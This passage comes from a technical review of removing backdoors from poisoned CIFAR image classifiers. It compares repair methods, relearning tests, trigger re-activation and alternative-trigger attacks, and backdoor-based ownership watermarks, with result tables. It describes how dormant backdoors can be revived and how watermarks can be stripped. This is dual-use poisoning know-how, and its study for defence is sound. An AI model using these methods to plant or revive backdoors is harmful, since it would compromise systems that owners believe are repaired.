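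Min and colleagues suspected that the last layer kept fine-tuning from changing the network's features much. Its weights already map the backdoor's features to the target class, and training on clean images does little to change the features that the earlier layers produce. To test this, they replaced the last layer's weights with random ones, froze them, and trained the other layers. Across four attacks at poison rates of 1% and 0.5%, average attack success fell from 89.94% to 15.11%, compared with 74.36% after plain fine-tuning. Average clean accuracy also fell, from 94.68% to 91.81%, because the last layer's weights stayed random.

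Feature Shift Tuning lets the last layer learn as well, but pushes it away from its old weights. It starts from a random last layer $w$ and minimises

$$L(\theta, w) + \alpha\,\langle w, w^{\text{old}}\rangle \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert w\rVert_2 = \lVert w^{\text{old}}\rVert_2.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of the earlier layers, and $\langle w, w^{\text{old}}\rangle$ multiplies matching entries of the new and old last layers and adds the results. If the old weights were (3, 4), the product would be 25 for unchanged weights, 0 for (4, −3) and −25 for (−3, −4). Minimising this product therefore turns the last layer away from its old direction, and the earlier layers must change their features to keep classifying clean images correctly. The constraint on length keeps the penalty from falling without limit as the new weights grow.

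The next table shows attack success at a poison rate of 0.5%, or 250 images. Min and colleagues used 1,000 clean images for the repairs. The "sharpness-aware" column gives results for their simplified version of FT-SAM.

| Attack | Before repair | Plain fine-tuning | Sharpness-aware | Feature Shift Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 99.07% | 43.04% | 0.02% |
| Blended | 92.46% | 75.99% | 29.32% | 0.06% |
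| SSBA | 50.20% | 12.69% | 1.98% | 0.04% |
| Label-consistent | 100% | 99.96% | 84.37% | 1.71% |

Feature Shift Tuning took only ten epochs and kept clean accuracy at about 93% for all four attacks. It cut the SIG attack's success rate from 93.76% to 0.01%, and Min and colleagues report that it works with as few as 50 clean images.

BadNets was among the easiest backdoors to remove at a 10% poison rate but is among the hardest here, so a ranking of triggers by persistence is valid only for the poison rate tested. The label-consistent row may help explain why Yang and colleagues' checkerboard, planted with just 20 correctly labelled images, survived FT-SAM almost unchanged.

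### Which clean images the owner has

Adding clean images helps fine-tuning remove some backdoors much more than others. When Zhu and colleagues used 5,000 images for plain fine-tuning instead of 2,500, the success rate of the Input-Aware attack fell from 65.85% to 10.44%, but that of the blended attack only fell from 82.22% to 77.20%. With only 500 images, FT-SAM brought the success rates of all ten attacks they tested below 5%, although clean accuracy fell by up to about three percentage points for the false-label attacks.

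The kind of image matters as well. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, compared five sources of clean CIFAR-10 repair data, always with 2,500 images:

- images the network had already seen in training
- CIFAR-10 images kept out of training
- artificial images from generative models
- images with altered brightness
- ImageNet photographs shrunk to CIFAR size

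Wei and colleagues ran each test five times. Fine-tuning on images from the original training set preserved clean accuracy best, but it sometimes failed to remove the backdoor, especially when plain fine-tuning was used against the blended attack. Unseen images worked better in that case. They suggest that unfamiliar images move the weights further from their starting values. This may also explain why Sha and colleagues' fine-tuning failed even though it used the entire training set.

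Repairing a network with unfamiliar images, however, lowered clean accuracy considerably, whether the images had altered brightness, were artificial or were outside photographs. The loss was greater for fine-tuning methods than for methods that change only a few parts of the network. Where seen images already removed the backdoor, unseen ones made the result less predictable, and attack success sometimes rose. Wei and colleagues propose learning a transformation that makes the repair images resemble the original training data, using the backdoored network as a guide. They report that this improves repairs with several kinds of data.

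Fine-tuning on images from the original training set protects accuracy, but an owner who suspects poisoning must first find clean ones. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming they knew exactly which images were poisoned. New photographs are less likely to be poisoned, but they may change the classifier in unwanted ways.

### Different results from shared code

Wu and colleagues built BackdoorBench because differing settings and hard-to-reproduce methods had made comparisons unfair. They ran tests with five poison rates, four network designs and four datasets. Sha, Zhu, Min, Wei and their colleagues all used BackdoorBench's code or default attack settings in their experiments, but their results still differ.

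Fine-tuning results for the blended attack on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poison rate differ between papers. After plain fine-tuning, Sha and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 97.8%, and Zhu and colleagues measured 82.22%. Min and colleagues reduced it to below 5% with little loss of clean accuracy by training only the last layer, at learning rates of 0.3 to 0.7. Shared code makes the attacks more alike, but each group still chooses the clean images, the layers to train and the learning rate. The network designs also differed slightly.

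Comparisons between the newer methods are no more stable. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) tested existing defences on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a 10% poison rate and 2,500 clean images. The table compares its results with the inventors' own figures for FT-SAM and Feature Shift Tuning, and with Zhu and colleagues' figures for Fine-Pruning.

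| Method | BadNets, earlier test | BadNets, 2025 test | Blended, earlier test | Blended, 2025 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | 0.84% | 100% | 8.32% | 13.96% |
| FT-SAM | 1.63% | 2.78% | 4.91% | 4.50% |
| Feature Shift Tuning (earlier test at 5% poison) | 0.00% | 100% | 3.07% | 36.19% |

Iwahana and colleagues found that FT-SAM worked about as well as its inventors had reported, and they had no reason to favour it because they were proposing a rival method. In their tests, Fine-Pruning and Feature Shift Tuning had no effect on BadNets, whose attack success rate stayed at 100%. That figure is not typical, because Zhu and colleagues reduced the rate to 5.63% with Fine-Pruning on a different network in their August 2026 paper on decoy shortcuts. But a model's owner can't tell in advance which result to expect.

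FT-SAM doesn't reliably remove every backdoor either. In Xu and colleagues' tests, described earlier, the blended attack and SIG still worked about half the time after fine-tuning with FT-SAM.

### Scores that hide weak repairs

Some papers combine the two main measures into one number. Zhu and colleagues' defence effectiveness rating is

$$\text{rating} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \max(0, \Delta_{\text{attack}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{clean}})\big),$$

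where $\Delta_{\text{attack}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{clean}}$ are the drops in attack success and clean accuracy. A method that does nothing scores 50%. Anti-Backdoor Learning scored 80.72% against SIG by cutting attack success to zero, but it also cut clean accuracy from 84.49% to 48.06%, and few owners would accept that trade. It is safer to read the two measures separately.

Weak evaluation is common in this field. Abad and colleagues reviewed defence papers and recorded the attacks, competing defences, measures, assumptions and code availability for each. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) summarises the review's findings as wide variation in experimental procedures, measures, assumptions about the attacker and defender, and choice of settings.

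Even with better scoring, the comparisons would still measure only how often the original trigger works immediately after the repair. A low success rate doesn't rule out that another pattern activates the same backdoor, or that the backdoor will return with further training.

### CIFAR-100 and damage to individual classes

Average clean accuracy can hide damage too. Song and colleagues measure the loss in each class $c$ as

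$$D_c = \max\big(0,\; A_c^{\text{before}} - A_c^{\text{after}}\big),$$

where $A_c$ is the clean accuracy for that class. If one CIFAR-100 class loses 52 percentage points and the others don't change, average accuracy falls by only 0.52 points. Gains in other classes can hide even that.

The experiments used 2,500 clean images, a 10% poison rate and a ResNet-18. Each cell below gives clean accuracy and attack success, except in the last column, which gives the largest loss in any class, in percentage points.

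| Dataset and attack | Before repair | Plain fine-tuning | Fine-Pruning | Largest class loss: fine-tuning / Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 90.96% / 94.51% | 90.40% / 3.00% | 90.96% / 2.23% | 2.60 / 1.57 |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 91.65% / 99.53% | 92.58% / 9.83% | 91.98% / 6.23% | 0.75 / 2.20 |
| CIFAR-10, Input-Aware | 90.71% / 95.06% | never reached 10% | 92.85% / 7.37% | – / 2.17 |
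| CIFAR-100, BadNets | 66.39% / 88.93% | 65.81% / 1.81% | 65.84% / 3.74% | 13.67 / 16.00 |
| CIFAR-100, WaNet | 69.72% / 99.40% | 71.70% / 8.99% | 68.58% / 6.03% | 9.00 / 15.67 |
| CIFAR-100, Input-Aware | 63.57% / 86.25% | never reached 10% | 68.74% / 8.35% | – / 9.67 |

These figures are favourable to the repairs. Song and colleagues saved several versions of each repaired network and chose the one with the highest clean accuracy among those with attack success of at most 10%. An owner who doesn't know the trigger cannot make that choice. Song and colleagues also left out runs in which no version met the 10% limit, such as one of the three runs of plain fine-tuning against WaNet on CIFAR-10.

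The 10% limit is especially lenient on CIFAR-100. Fine-tuning made the WaNet backdoor much weaker but clearly did not remove it. The fine-tuned model still assigned 8.99% of triggered images to the target class, or about 890 of 9,900. A clean network of the same accuracy would assign about 28 images to that class if its mistakes were spread evenly over the classes.

Feature Shift Tuning again worked better against clean-label attacks than it had against BadNets in the 2025 comparison. With half of a CIFAR-10 class poisoned and 1,000 clean images for the repair, it lowered the success rate of the label-consistent attack from 99.92% to 0.36% and that of SIG from 98.08% to 1.70%. No class lost as much as three percentage points of accuracy.

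The worst damage in the study came from a method that finds and removes neurons sensitive to small disturbances. Against BadNets on CIFAR-100, it lowered average accuracy by 1.91 points but target-class accuracy by 52 points, and the target class was the worst affected in all three runs. In 36 of 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair method, however, the target class was never the worst affected, and different repairs usually harmed different classes. An owner who has identified the target class therefore still can't protect accuracy by checking that class alone.

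Some of the smaller losses may be unrelated to backdoors. Each CIFAR-100 class has only 100 test images, so a loss of 13.67 points, the largest among the 100 classes, means about 14 more mistakes. Fine-tuning a clean network in the same way would show how much of this is ordinary variation. A loss of 52 points is too large to be ordinary variation, especially when it occurs in the same class in every run.

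## Tests of what remains after a backdoor seems removed

A repair can lower the attack's success rate to that of a clean model and still leave most of the backdoor in the network. Suppose a photograph of a truck scores 6 for "truck" and 1 for "deer". When the attacker's block is added to the photograph, a detector inside the network produces a signal of 4, which the last layer doubles and adds to the "deer" score. The "deer" score rises to 9, and the attack succeeds. If fine-tuning halves the last layer's weight from 2 to 1, the "deer" score reaches only 5, which is below the "truck" score of 6. The attack now fails on this image, although the detector still responds to the block with a signal of 4.

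An attacker could revive this backdoor by raising the weight from 1 to just over 1.25, which should take much less training than building a detector from nothing. The attacker could also leave the network unchanged and alter the trigger until the detector's signal exceeds 5. Researchers have tried both methods on repaired CIFAR classifiers.

### The relearning test and its control

In a relearning test, the tester retrains a repaired model on a few poisoned images and measures how far attack success rises. Any network learns a trigger if it sees enough poisoned images, so the result means little unless the tester compares it with the result for a model that never had the backdoor and was retrained in exactly the same way.

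Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, used so few poisoned images that this control model learned almost nothing from them. For CIFAR-10, they used five poisoned images for BadNets, one for the blended attack, ten for SSBA and two for the label-consistent attack. They added clean images to make 1,000 in total and trained for five epochs. They warn that as few as ten BadNets images would have raised attack success considerably in the control too.

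This test may not distinguish a repaired model from a control for some triggers. A single poisoned image is enough to plant Yang and colleagues' checkerboard, so the control might learn it about as fast as the repaired model.

Min and colleagues also included an "exact" repair, in which the owner knows the trigger and fine-tunes on triggered images with their correct labels. Real owners rarely know the trigger, but this repair shows whether a model can resist relearning at all. The table gives attack success before and after relearning for a ResNet-18 with a 5% poison rate.

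| Model | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.57% → 0.20% | 0.90% → 8.12% | 0.61% → 1.26% | 0.81% → 1.33% |
| Exact repair | 0.94% → 1.08% | 3.37% → 4.93% | 0.53% → 2.47% | 0.52% → 0.41% |
| ANP | 4.24% → 100% | 0.30% → 54.93% | 0.44% → 82.74% | 0.92% → 97.92% |
| I-BAU | 1.61% → 100% | 5.77% → 100% | 1.63% → 93.99% | 2.49% → 99.29% |
| FT-SAM | 2.14% → 100% | 2.01% → 78.93% | 4.80% → 72.20% | 3.14% → 97.91% |
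| Feature Shift Tuning | 0.78% → 100% | 0.81% → 99.87% | 0.63% → 85.53% | 0.41% → 90.36% |
| BTI | 1.08% → 100% | 0.00% → 99.8% | 2.46% → 68.57% | 2.64% → 99.97% |

ANP prunes neurons that are sensitive to small disturbances. I-BAU trains the network to resist patterns that cause misclassification, and BTI reconstructs the trigger and trains the network to ignore it. All five practical repairs had worked by the usual measure, since attack success was below 6%. After relearning, attack success was between 55% and 100% for the repaired networks but never exceeded 8.12% for the control. Min and colleagues call this "superficial safety".

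The columns can't be used to rank the triggers by persistence, because each trigger had a different number of poisoned images and the blended overlay was twice as opaque at test time as in training. SSBA generally recovered less than BadNets even though it had twice as many poisoned images, which suggests that its faint, varying pattern is harder to relearn, though it may also be harder to learn in the first place.

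The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, where the test used 25 poisoned images for BadNets, 10 for the blended attack and 35 for SSBA. After FT-SAM, attack success returned to 95.30%, 97.90% and 78.35%, respectively. After BTI, it returned to 59.29%, 70.44% and 46.10%. The control stayed below 2% for all three attacks.

A few repairs held up better than the main result suggests. At a 1% poison rate on CIFAR-10, ANP's repair of the blended backdoor barely changed, from 0.29% to 0.82%. On a DenseNet-161, FT-SAM's repair of the label-consistent backdoor rose only from 2.52% to 12.23%, compared with 4.44% for the control. These cases follow no clear pattern by trigger, network or poison rate.

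### Distance from the backdoored weights

Min and colleagues explain the results by how far a repair moves the network's weights. Like Wei and colleagues, they test networks along the straight line from the backdoored weights $W_0$ to the repaired weights $W_1$:

$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1.$$

With most repairs, attack success rose above 20% once the backdoored weights made up more than half of the mixture. With the exact repair, it was still no more than 2% at the halfway point and stayed low until the backdoored weights made up over 80%. Relearning would therefore have to move an exactly repaired network most of the way back to the backdoored weights, which is further than it would have to move a network with an ordinary repair.

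They also interpolated linearly between the weights of each ordinary repair and those of the exact one. Attack success stayed low all along these lines, so the repaired networks seem to lie in one connected region without a working backdoor. Ordinary repairs seem to stop near the edge of that region. Clean accuracy hardly changes between the repaired weights and the backdoored ones, so the clean images in a relearning test do little to stop the backdoor from returning. This fits Wei and colleagues' view that fine-tuning does not move the weights far enough.

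The measurement uses fractions of each line, not lengths, so it does not prove that the exact repair moved the weights farther. Better evidence comes from a repair that Min and colleagues designed to increase the distance, called Path-Aware Minimization (PAM). At each step, PAM computes the gradient at a point shifted back towards the backdoored weights, where the backdoor is more active, and applies it to the current weights:

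$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\nabla L\!\left(W + \rho\,\frac{W_0 - W}{\lVert W_0 - W\rVert}\right).$$

The loss $L$ covers clean images and images with BTI's reconstructed trigger, all with correct labels. The shift $\rho$ controls how far back the method looks. For the blended attack on CIFAR-10, larger shifts gave more resistance and slightly lower accuracy:

| Shift $\rho$ | Clean accuracy after repair | Attack success after repair | Attack success after relearning |
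|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.03% | 6.33% | 33.29% |
| 0.3 | 93.64% | 2.07% | 10.06% |
| 0.5 | 93.34% | 1.67% | 2.69% |
| 0.7 | 92.12% | 0.50% | 2.62% |
| 0.9 | 91.99% | 1.00% | 0.30% |

After PAM, relearning brought attack success to only 4.55% on average across the four attacks in the main experiment. The reconstructed triggers cannot explain this, since BTI uses the same ones and its repairs failed the test. When BTI was combined with FT-SAM, attack success still returned to at least 92%. PAM's result is therefore probably due to the shift towards the backdoored weights, as the distance account predicts.

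### Changing the trigger instead of the network

Most attackers cannot retrain a model that someone else has repaired and deployed, but they can change the images they submit to it. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) search for a small change to the original trigger that makes it work again on many images. The search can use the repaired model's weights, its outputs, or other repaired models that the attacker trains as substitutes. They tested seven attacks on image classifiers, with CIFAR-10 among the datasets, and report that the altered triggers easily re-activate backdoors that existing repairs had left in the model but inactive.

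They also look for the dormant backdoor inside the network. They pick out the neurons that respond most to the trigger in the backdoored model, then measure how similarly those neurons behave in the repaired model. If $S_{\text{repaired}}$ and $S_{\text{clean}}$ are the similarities of the repaired and clean models to the backdoored one, the backdoor existence coefficient is the average over layers of

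$$\frac{S_{\text{repaired}} - S_{\text{clean}}}{1 - S_{\text{clean}}}.$$

The coefficient is 0 for a clean model and 1 for the backdoored model. If a layer's similarity to the backdoored model were 0.85 in the repaired model and 0.4 in the clean one, that layer would score 0.75. The coefficient stayed high in repaired models whose attack success had fallen almost to zero.

However, the coefficient is a poor substitute for a relearning test, because similar internal activity does not mean that a backdoor will return quickly. In their 2026 paper on catastrophic forgetting, Zhu and colleagues ran a relearning test on CIFAR-10 and also measured a version of the coefficient limited to the later layers. On the original scale, their BadNets model scored about 0.62 after ANP and about 0.11 after SAU, a repair based on adversarial training. Relearning restored attack success to only 3.60% after ANP,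 but to 96.90% after SAU. WaNet showed the same reversal. The trigger-sensitive neurons may stay active without much influence on the output, or a small remnant may be easy to reconnect.

Min and colleagues developed their own re-activation method, which computes a faint change to each image so that the repaired model classifies the image as it would after relearning the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, adding this change to triggered images raised attack success by 66.13 percentage points on average. Adding it to images without the trigger had little effect, so the attack still depended partly on the trigger.

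The first version of the search also found patterns that fooled a model that had never had a backdoor. Adding a penalty for changes that fooled the exactly repaired model largely eliminated this success on clean models. The low success rate on clean models is therefore partly a result of the search's design, since the penalty steers it away from patterns that work on any network. The search still found patterns that worked on the repaired models but not on clean ones, which is informative.

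### The backdoor direction

Abad and colleagues argue in their 2026 work on alternative triggers that defenders concentrate too much on the original pattern. If the network turns many different patterns into similar internal features, teaching it to ignore one of them may leave the others working. To find where the trigger pushes an image, they average the features $\phi$ of clean images and of the same images with the trigger, and take the difference:

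$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{triggered}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{triggered}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}\rVert}.$$

If a network had only two features, and they averaged (2, 1) on clean images and (5, 5) on triggered ones, the difference would be (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives the backdoor direction $d$ = (0.6, 0.8). Any change to an image that moves its features along $d$ has a similar effect on the last layer, even if the change looks nothing like the original trigger.

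In a CIFAR-10 network with a BadNets backdoor, moving the features of 100 clean images along the backdoor's direction raised the average probability of the target class from about 7% to about 90% at 60% of the usual displacement, and to nearly 100% at the full displacement. This confirms that the direction leads to the target class. But these features feed straight into the last layer, so any direction that raises the target score enough would do the same. Comparing the backdoor's direction with the direction from clean images to ordinary target-class images would show whether it is distinctive.

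They then search for alternative triggers by changing each image slightly, rewarding changes that produce the target label and move the features along $d$. Before any repair, these triggers worked on 92% to 100% of CIFAR-10 images on a ResNet-18, depending on the original attack. On CIFAR-100, the range was 80% to 99%.

The next table shows what happened after two repairs on CIFAR-10. BAN fine-tunes a network while disturbing its neurons, and NAD fine-tunes it to match the internal attention patterns of a clean network.

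| Original attack | Original trigger after BAN | Alternative triggers after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Alternative triggers after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
| WaNet | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |
| Blended | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| Input-Aware | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |

Abad and colleagues summarise their findings by saying that alternative triggers worked more than 90% of the time after defences had reduced the original trigger's success rate to chance. The rates in this table are lower, between 63% and 87%. Abad and colleagues obtained rates above 90% in another CIFAR-10 experiment, in which they fine-tuned networks on alternative triggers with correct labels and then searched for new ones. New triggers limited to a change of 8 per colour value worked 97.24% of the time for BadNets, 99.04% for WaNet and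 95.13% for the blended attack. But the fine-tuning in that experiment had failed to suppress even the triggers it used.

### Whether ordinary adversarial perturbations explain the result

Small computed changes to an image can make a classifier without a backdoor give a chosen wrong answer. A high success rate for alternative triggers is therefore evidence of a surviving backdoor only if the same search succeeds less often on a clean network. Abad and colleagues tested clean networks only with the original triggers, which worked no better than chance. They report no targeted search on a clean network, with or without guidance from the backdoor direction.

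Their other results make this gap more serious. An ordinary targeted attack, which aims for the target label and ignores the backdoor direction, did nearly as well on the backdoored CIFAR-10 networks. With changes of up to 8 per colour value, it succeeded 98.18% of the time for BadNets, 96.99% for the blended attack, 99.07% for WaNet and only 22.34% for Input-Aware. With a limit of 32, the Input-Aware rate was 93.63%.

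They reply that their guided search uses the backdoor and not some unrelated weakness, because it follows the backdoor direction more closely. But the search rewards closer alignment, so this would happen whether or not the direction belonged to a backdoor. Their formal definition doesn't separate the two cases either, because the "backdoor region" includes every set of features that the network assigns to the target class, even those of genuine target-class photographs.

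An untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong answer, rarely sent images to the target class (only 1.03% of the time for WaNet). This hints that alternative triggers may not depend on a surviving backdoor. Abad and colleagues explain that such an attack crosses the nearest class boundary, and that the backdoor region is not close to most images. That is plausible, but it means the untargeted result can't help distinguish a surviving backdoor from a network that is simply easy to fool. At present, alternative triggers show that a repaired network is still easy to fool, and the relearning results are much better evidence that something of the backdoor remains.

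### Repaired models that resisted relearning

In the 2026 paper on catastrophic forgetting, Zhu and colleagues define complete removal as giving the same answers as a clean model on both clean and triggered images:

$$f_{\text{repaired}}(x) = f_{\text{clean}}(x) \quad\text{for all clean and triggered } x.$$

This condition covers only the network's predictions, so a network could meet it and still relearn the backdoor quickly. The accompanying repair method, BI-BAU, does more than the definition requires. It alters clean images until the backdoored model assigns them to the target class, while keeping the true object recognisable, and trains on them with correct labels. It also pushes the weights away from those of the backdoored model in directions that matter for the altered images.

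They compared it with an idealised repair that fine-tunes on real triggered images with correct labels, much like the exact repair above. The table shows attack success after relearning for ten attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. The BI-BAU column shows results for the version that does not need to know the target class. Refool adds a reflection to the image.

| Attack | Poisoned images | Idealised repair | BI-BAU | PAM | ANP |
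|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 5 | 0.00% | 3.60% | 58.10% | 3.60% |
| Blended | 1 | 0.00% | 4.30% | 20.00% | 27.50% |
| WaNet | 5 | 0.10% | 12.80% | 19.40% | 6.90% |
| Input-Aware | 5 | 0.80% | 7.00% | 9.60% | 51.60% |
| SSBA | 5 | 26.10% | 7.00% | 1.90% | 44.90% |
| Refool | 2 | 70.80% | 11.60% | 82.50% | 75.00% |
| SIG | 2 | 0.00% | 33.77% | 69.62% | 71.17% |
| Narcissus | 2 | 2.60% | 20.92% | 72.66% | 99.34% |
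| Adap-Blend | 2 | 0.00% | 4.90% | 72.50% | 62.60% |
| Adap-Patch | 2 | 0.00% | 19.00% | 45.60% | 70.90% |
| Average | – | 10.04% | 12.48% | 45.18% | 51.35% |

The average attack success rate after BI-BAU is within 2.5 percentage points of the rate after the idealised repair, mostly because the idealised repair failed against Refool. Without Refool, the averages are 3.3% for the idealised repair and 12.6% for BI-BAU. BI-BAU also lowered average clean accuracy more, from 90.32% to 84.18%, compared with 87.35% after the idealised repair.

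Adversarial training tends to make networks less sensitive to small patterns, so BI-BAU's networks might resist any new trigger, not just the old one. In an ablation on four attacks, relearning restored attack success to 65.67% on average after plain adversarial training, compared with 5.50% after the full method, which suggests that adversarial training alone doesn't explain the resistance. Relearning with an unrelated trigger would test more directly whether the networks resist any trigger. A network given the idealised repair may also resist relearning better than a clean model would, because the repair trains it to ignore the trigger, which a clean model has never learned to do.

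An owner may also find it hard to reproduce BI-BAU's results. Zhu and colleagues used different settings for Refool, SIG, Narcissus and the two Adap attacks than for the others, and an owner who doesn't know the attack can't tell which settings to use. Min and colleagues also varied PAM's shift by attack, though they suggest choosing it by watching clean accuracy.

The two groups report very different figures for the same repairs. At a 10% poison rate with five BadNets images, Min and colleagues found that relearning brought attack success to 1.47% after PAM and 100% after ANP, while Zhu and colleagues found 58.10% after PAM and 3.60% after ANP. Zhu and colleagues' ANP model had lost about four points of clean accuracy during repair, compared with less than half a point in Min and colleagues' test, so heavier pruning may have destroyed more of the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues also report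 adding clean images equal to 0.02% of the training set, or ten images, while Min and colleagues used nearly 1,000. A relearning result evidently depends on the retraining procedure as well as the repair.

SIG and Narcissus were the hardest triggers for BI-BAU. Both also returned strongly after PAM, as SIG did after ANP. ANP had never removed Narcissus, which still succeeded 97.52% of the time before relearning. Zhu and colleagues attribute these results to overlap between these clean-label triggers and ordinary image features, which makes the backdoor hard to remove without harming accuracy. But the idealised repair resisted relearning almost perfectly for both triggers, so the overlap does not make lasting removal impossible for an owner who knows the trigger. At the poisoning rate used here, Narcissus also takes only 25 poisoned images to plant, compared with 5,000 for BadNets, so the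 two images used for relearning are a much larger fraction of the original dose. Zhu and colleagues report that clean models generally resist relearning, but a separate control figure for Narcissus would show how much of its return is new learning.

None of these experiments included a label-only attack. By the usual measure, FT-SAM nearly erased the FLIP and GCB backdoors, but it also nearly erased other backdoors that came back within five epochs.

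## Watermarks and backdoors built to outlast further training

Some owners plant a backdoor in their own network as a watermark, and they want it to last. A company that sells a trained network may want to recognise it later if a customer copies it, fine-tunes the copy and resells it. The company can train the network to give unusual answers to a secret set of images, then send those images to a suspect service and count how often it gives the same answers. A thief can try to remove the watermark with the same methods an owner would use to repair a poisoned model.

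### A secret set of abstract images

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, collected 100 abstract images and gave each one a random label. They added two of these images to every training batch of 100. The images share no pattern that could be stamped on other pictures, so the network has to memorise each one. Researchers usually measure such a watermark by its trigger accuracy, the share of secret images that receive their assigned labels.

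| Network | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: trigger accuracy | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | CIFAR-100: trigger accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 93.42% | 7% | 74.01% | 1% |
| Watermark present from the start | 93.81% | 100% | 73.67% | 100% |
| Watermark added to a finished network | 93.65% | 100% | 73.62% | 100% |

Random labels make it easy to judge how strong the evidence is. An unmarked ten-class network matches each random label with a probability of one in ten, whatever it answers. The chance that it matches at least $m$ of the 100 labels is

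$$\sum_{k=m}^{100}\binom{100}{k}\,0.1^k\,0.9^{100-k},$$

which is below one in four million for $m = 30$. A watermark can therefore fade to 30% and still identify a network, while an attacker whose trigger works 30% of the time has lost most of the attack. Adi and colleagues' formal rule is stricter. It allows the network about the same error rate on the secret images as on ordinary ones, so a CIFAR-10 network would have to get about 94 of the 100 right. The owner must also publish a sealed record of the images and labels in advance. Otherwise, anyone could look at a network's answers and choose "secret" images to match.

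To imitate a thief, they trained the marked networks further, with as many images and epochs as in the original training. They used four procedures, updating either only the last layer or all layers, and starting the last layer from either its existing weights or random ones. A watermark present from the start kept roughly its full trigger accuracy under all four, on both datasets. A watermark added to a finished network never did better and sometimes did much worse. On CIFAR-100, its trigger accuracy fell sharply when they randomised the last layer and then trained the whole network.

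Adi and colleagues also planted a second set of 100 images in an already watermarked network, as a rival might, training for as many epochs as they had used for the first set. After further training of all layers, the original watermark remained, while the new one had faded considerably. This result suggests that longer exposure to the poison is not the only reason backdoors planted early also usually lasted longer in the experiment with drifting colours.

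The watermark weakened more when the network learned a new task. After 20 epochs of training on STL-10, trigger accuracy was 72% for the CIFAR-10 network and 62% for the CIFAR-100 network. Both figures are far above chance, but Adi and colleagues measured them by restoring the original last layer, which an owner can't do if they can only send images to a thief's service.

### Whether fine-tuning removes a watermark

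Adi and colleagues fine-tuned at the final learning rate of the original 60-epoch training. That rate had started at 0.1 and fallen tenfold every 20 epochs, ending at 0.001. Backdoors faded only gradually at that rate in Sha and colleagues' experiments, so the watermark had survived a rather gentle test.

*REFIT* (2019) showed that fine-tuning with a well-chosen learning rate schedule can remove watermarks, even when the thief has little training data. Penalising changes to important weights and adding unlabelled images limited the loss of accuracy. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *How Robust is Image Classification Deep Neural Network Watermarking?*, then tested many schemes against many removal methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Every scheme failed against at least one method, though no single method removed every watermark. This result favours the thief, who can try several methods,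 while the owner has to choose a scheme in advance. However, a thief who doesn't know the secret images can't easily tell which method has worked.

In *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025) compared five watermarking schemes on CIFAR-10, including the one by Adi and colleagues. They used 200 secret images of four kinds: CIFAR photographs with noise, with overlaid text or with adversarial changes, and unrelated photographs of house numbers. They then fine-tuned the networks for 50 epochs on images kept out of the original training. Trigger accuracy fell for all five schemes, and none was consistently best.

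Gan, Li and colleagues designed one of the five to withstand small changes to the weights (*Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability*, 2023). On a small vision transformer, it held up well at the lowest learning rate. This fits its design, because a low rate moves the weights less.

Watermarks usually lasted longer when all 200 secret images had the same label, but using one label also weakens the evidence of ownership. If the secret images are house numbers all labeled "airplane", an unmarked network that tends to classify unfamiliar pictures as airplanes could match many of the labels. The calculation for random labels no longer applies, so the owner would need to measure how often unmarked networks match the labels.

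### Watermarks that return without their secret images

Ngo and colleagues then retrained the fine-tuned networks for 30 epochs on the original training data, without any of the secret images. Many watermarks came back, in some cases to 100% trigger accuracy. Recovery was clearest for the house numbers and worst for images with overlaid text, whose watermarks sometimes faded further.

Ngo and colleagues explain that gentle fine-tuning leaves the weights near the point where the network had learned both the ordinary task and the watermark, and that training on the original images again moves them back towards it. This agrees with the relearning tests, in which most repaired networks seemed to stay close to their backdoored weights. But those tests used at least one poisoned image, and here clean images were enough. If the same thing happens with patterned triggers, an owner could restore a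 faded backdoor just by retraining on the old data. Ngo and colleagues tested only fixed sets of secret images, which a network may store differently from a trigger that works on any picture.

They argue that only a watermarked network would recover this way, but they did not retrain an unmarked network to check. Their test of model extraction partly fills this gap. In model extraction, a thief trains a new network on the outputs of the stolen one, much as in distillation. Retraining such copies on the original data did not raise trigger accuracy. The next table shows how much of the watermark reached the copies for three schemes on a ResNet-18, with a single label for all secret images. The entangled scheme trains the network to process secret and ordinary images similarly, so that a thief cannot easily separate them.

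| Scheme | Clean accuracy of the marked network | Copy: noise | Copy: text | Copy: house numbers | Copy: adversarial changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues | 87.5–87.8% | 0% | 1.5% | 18% | 19.5% |
| Gan and colleagues | 87.6–88.0% | 0% | 3.5% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| Entangled | 82.1–82.3% | 65.5% | 8.5% | 69% | 65% |

An unmarked network had a clean accuracy of 87.86%, so the entangled scheme lowered accuracy by more than five percentage points. The other two schemes barely lowered it but left little or no trace in most copies. Without a baseline for unmarked networks, it is hard to say how much of the 18% for house numbers comes from the watermark.

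### Newer watermarks and the tests behind them

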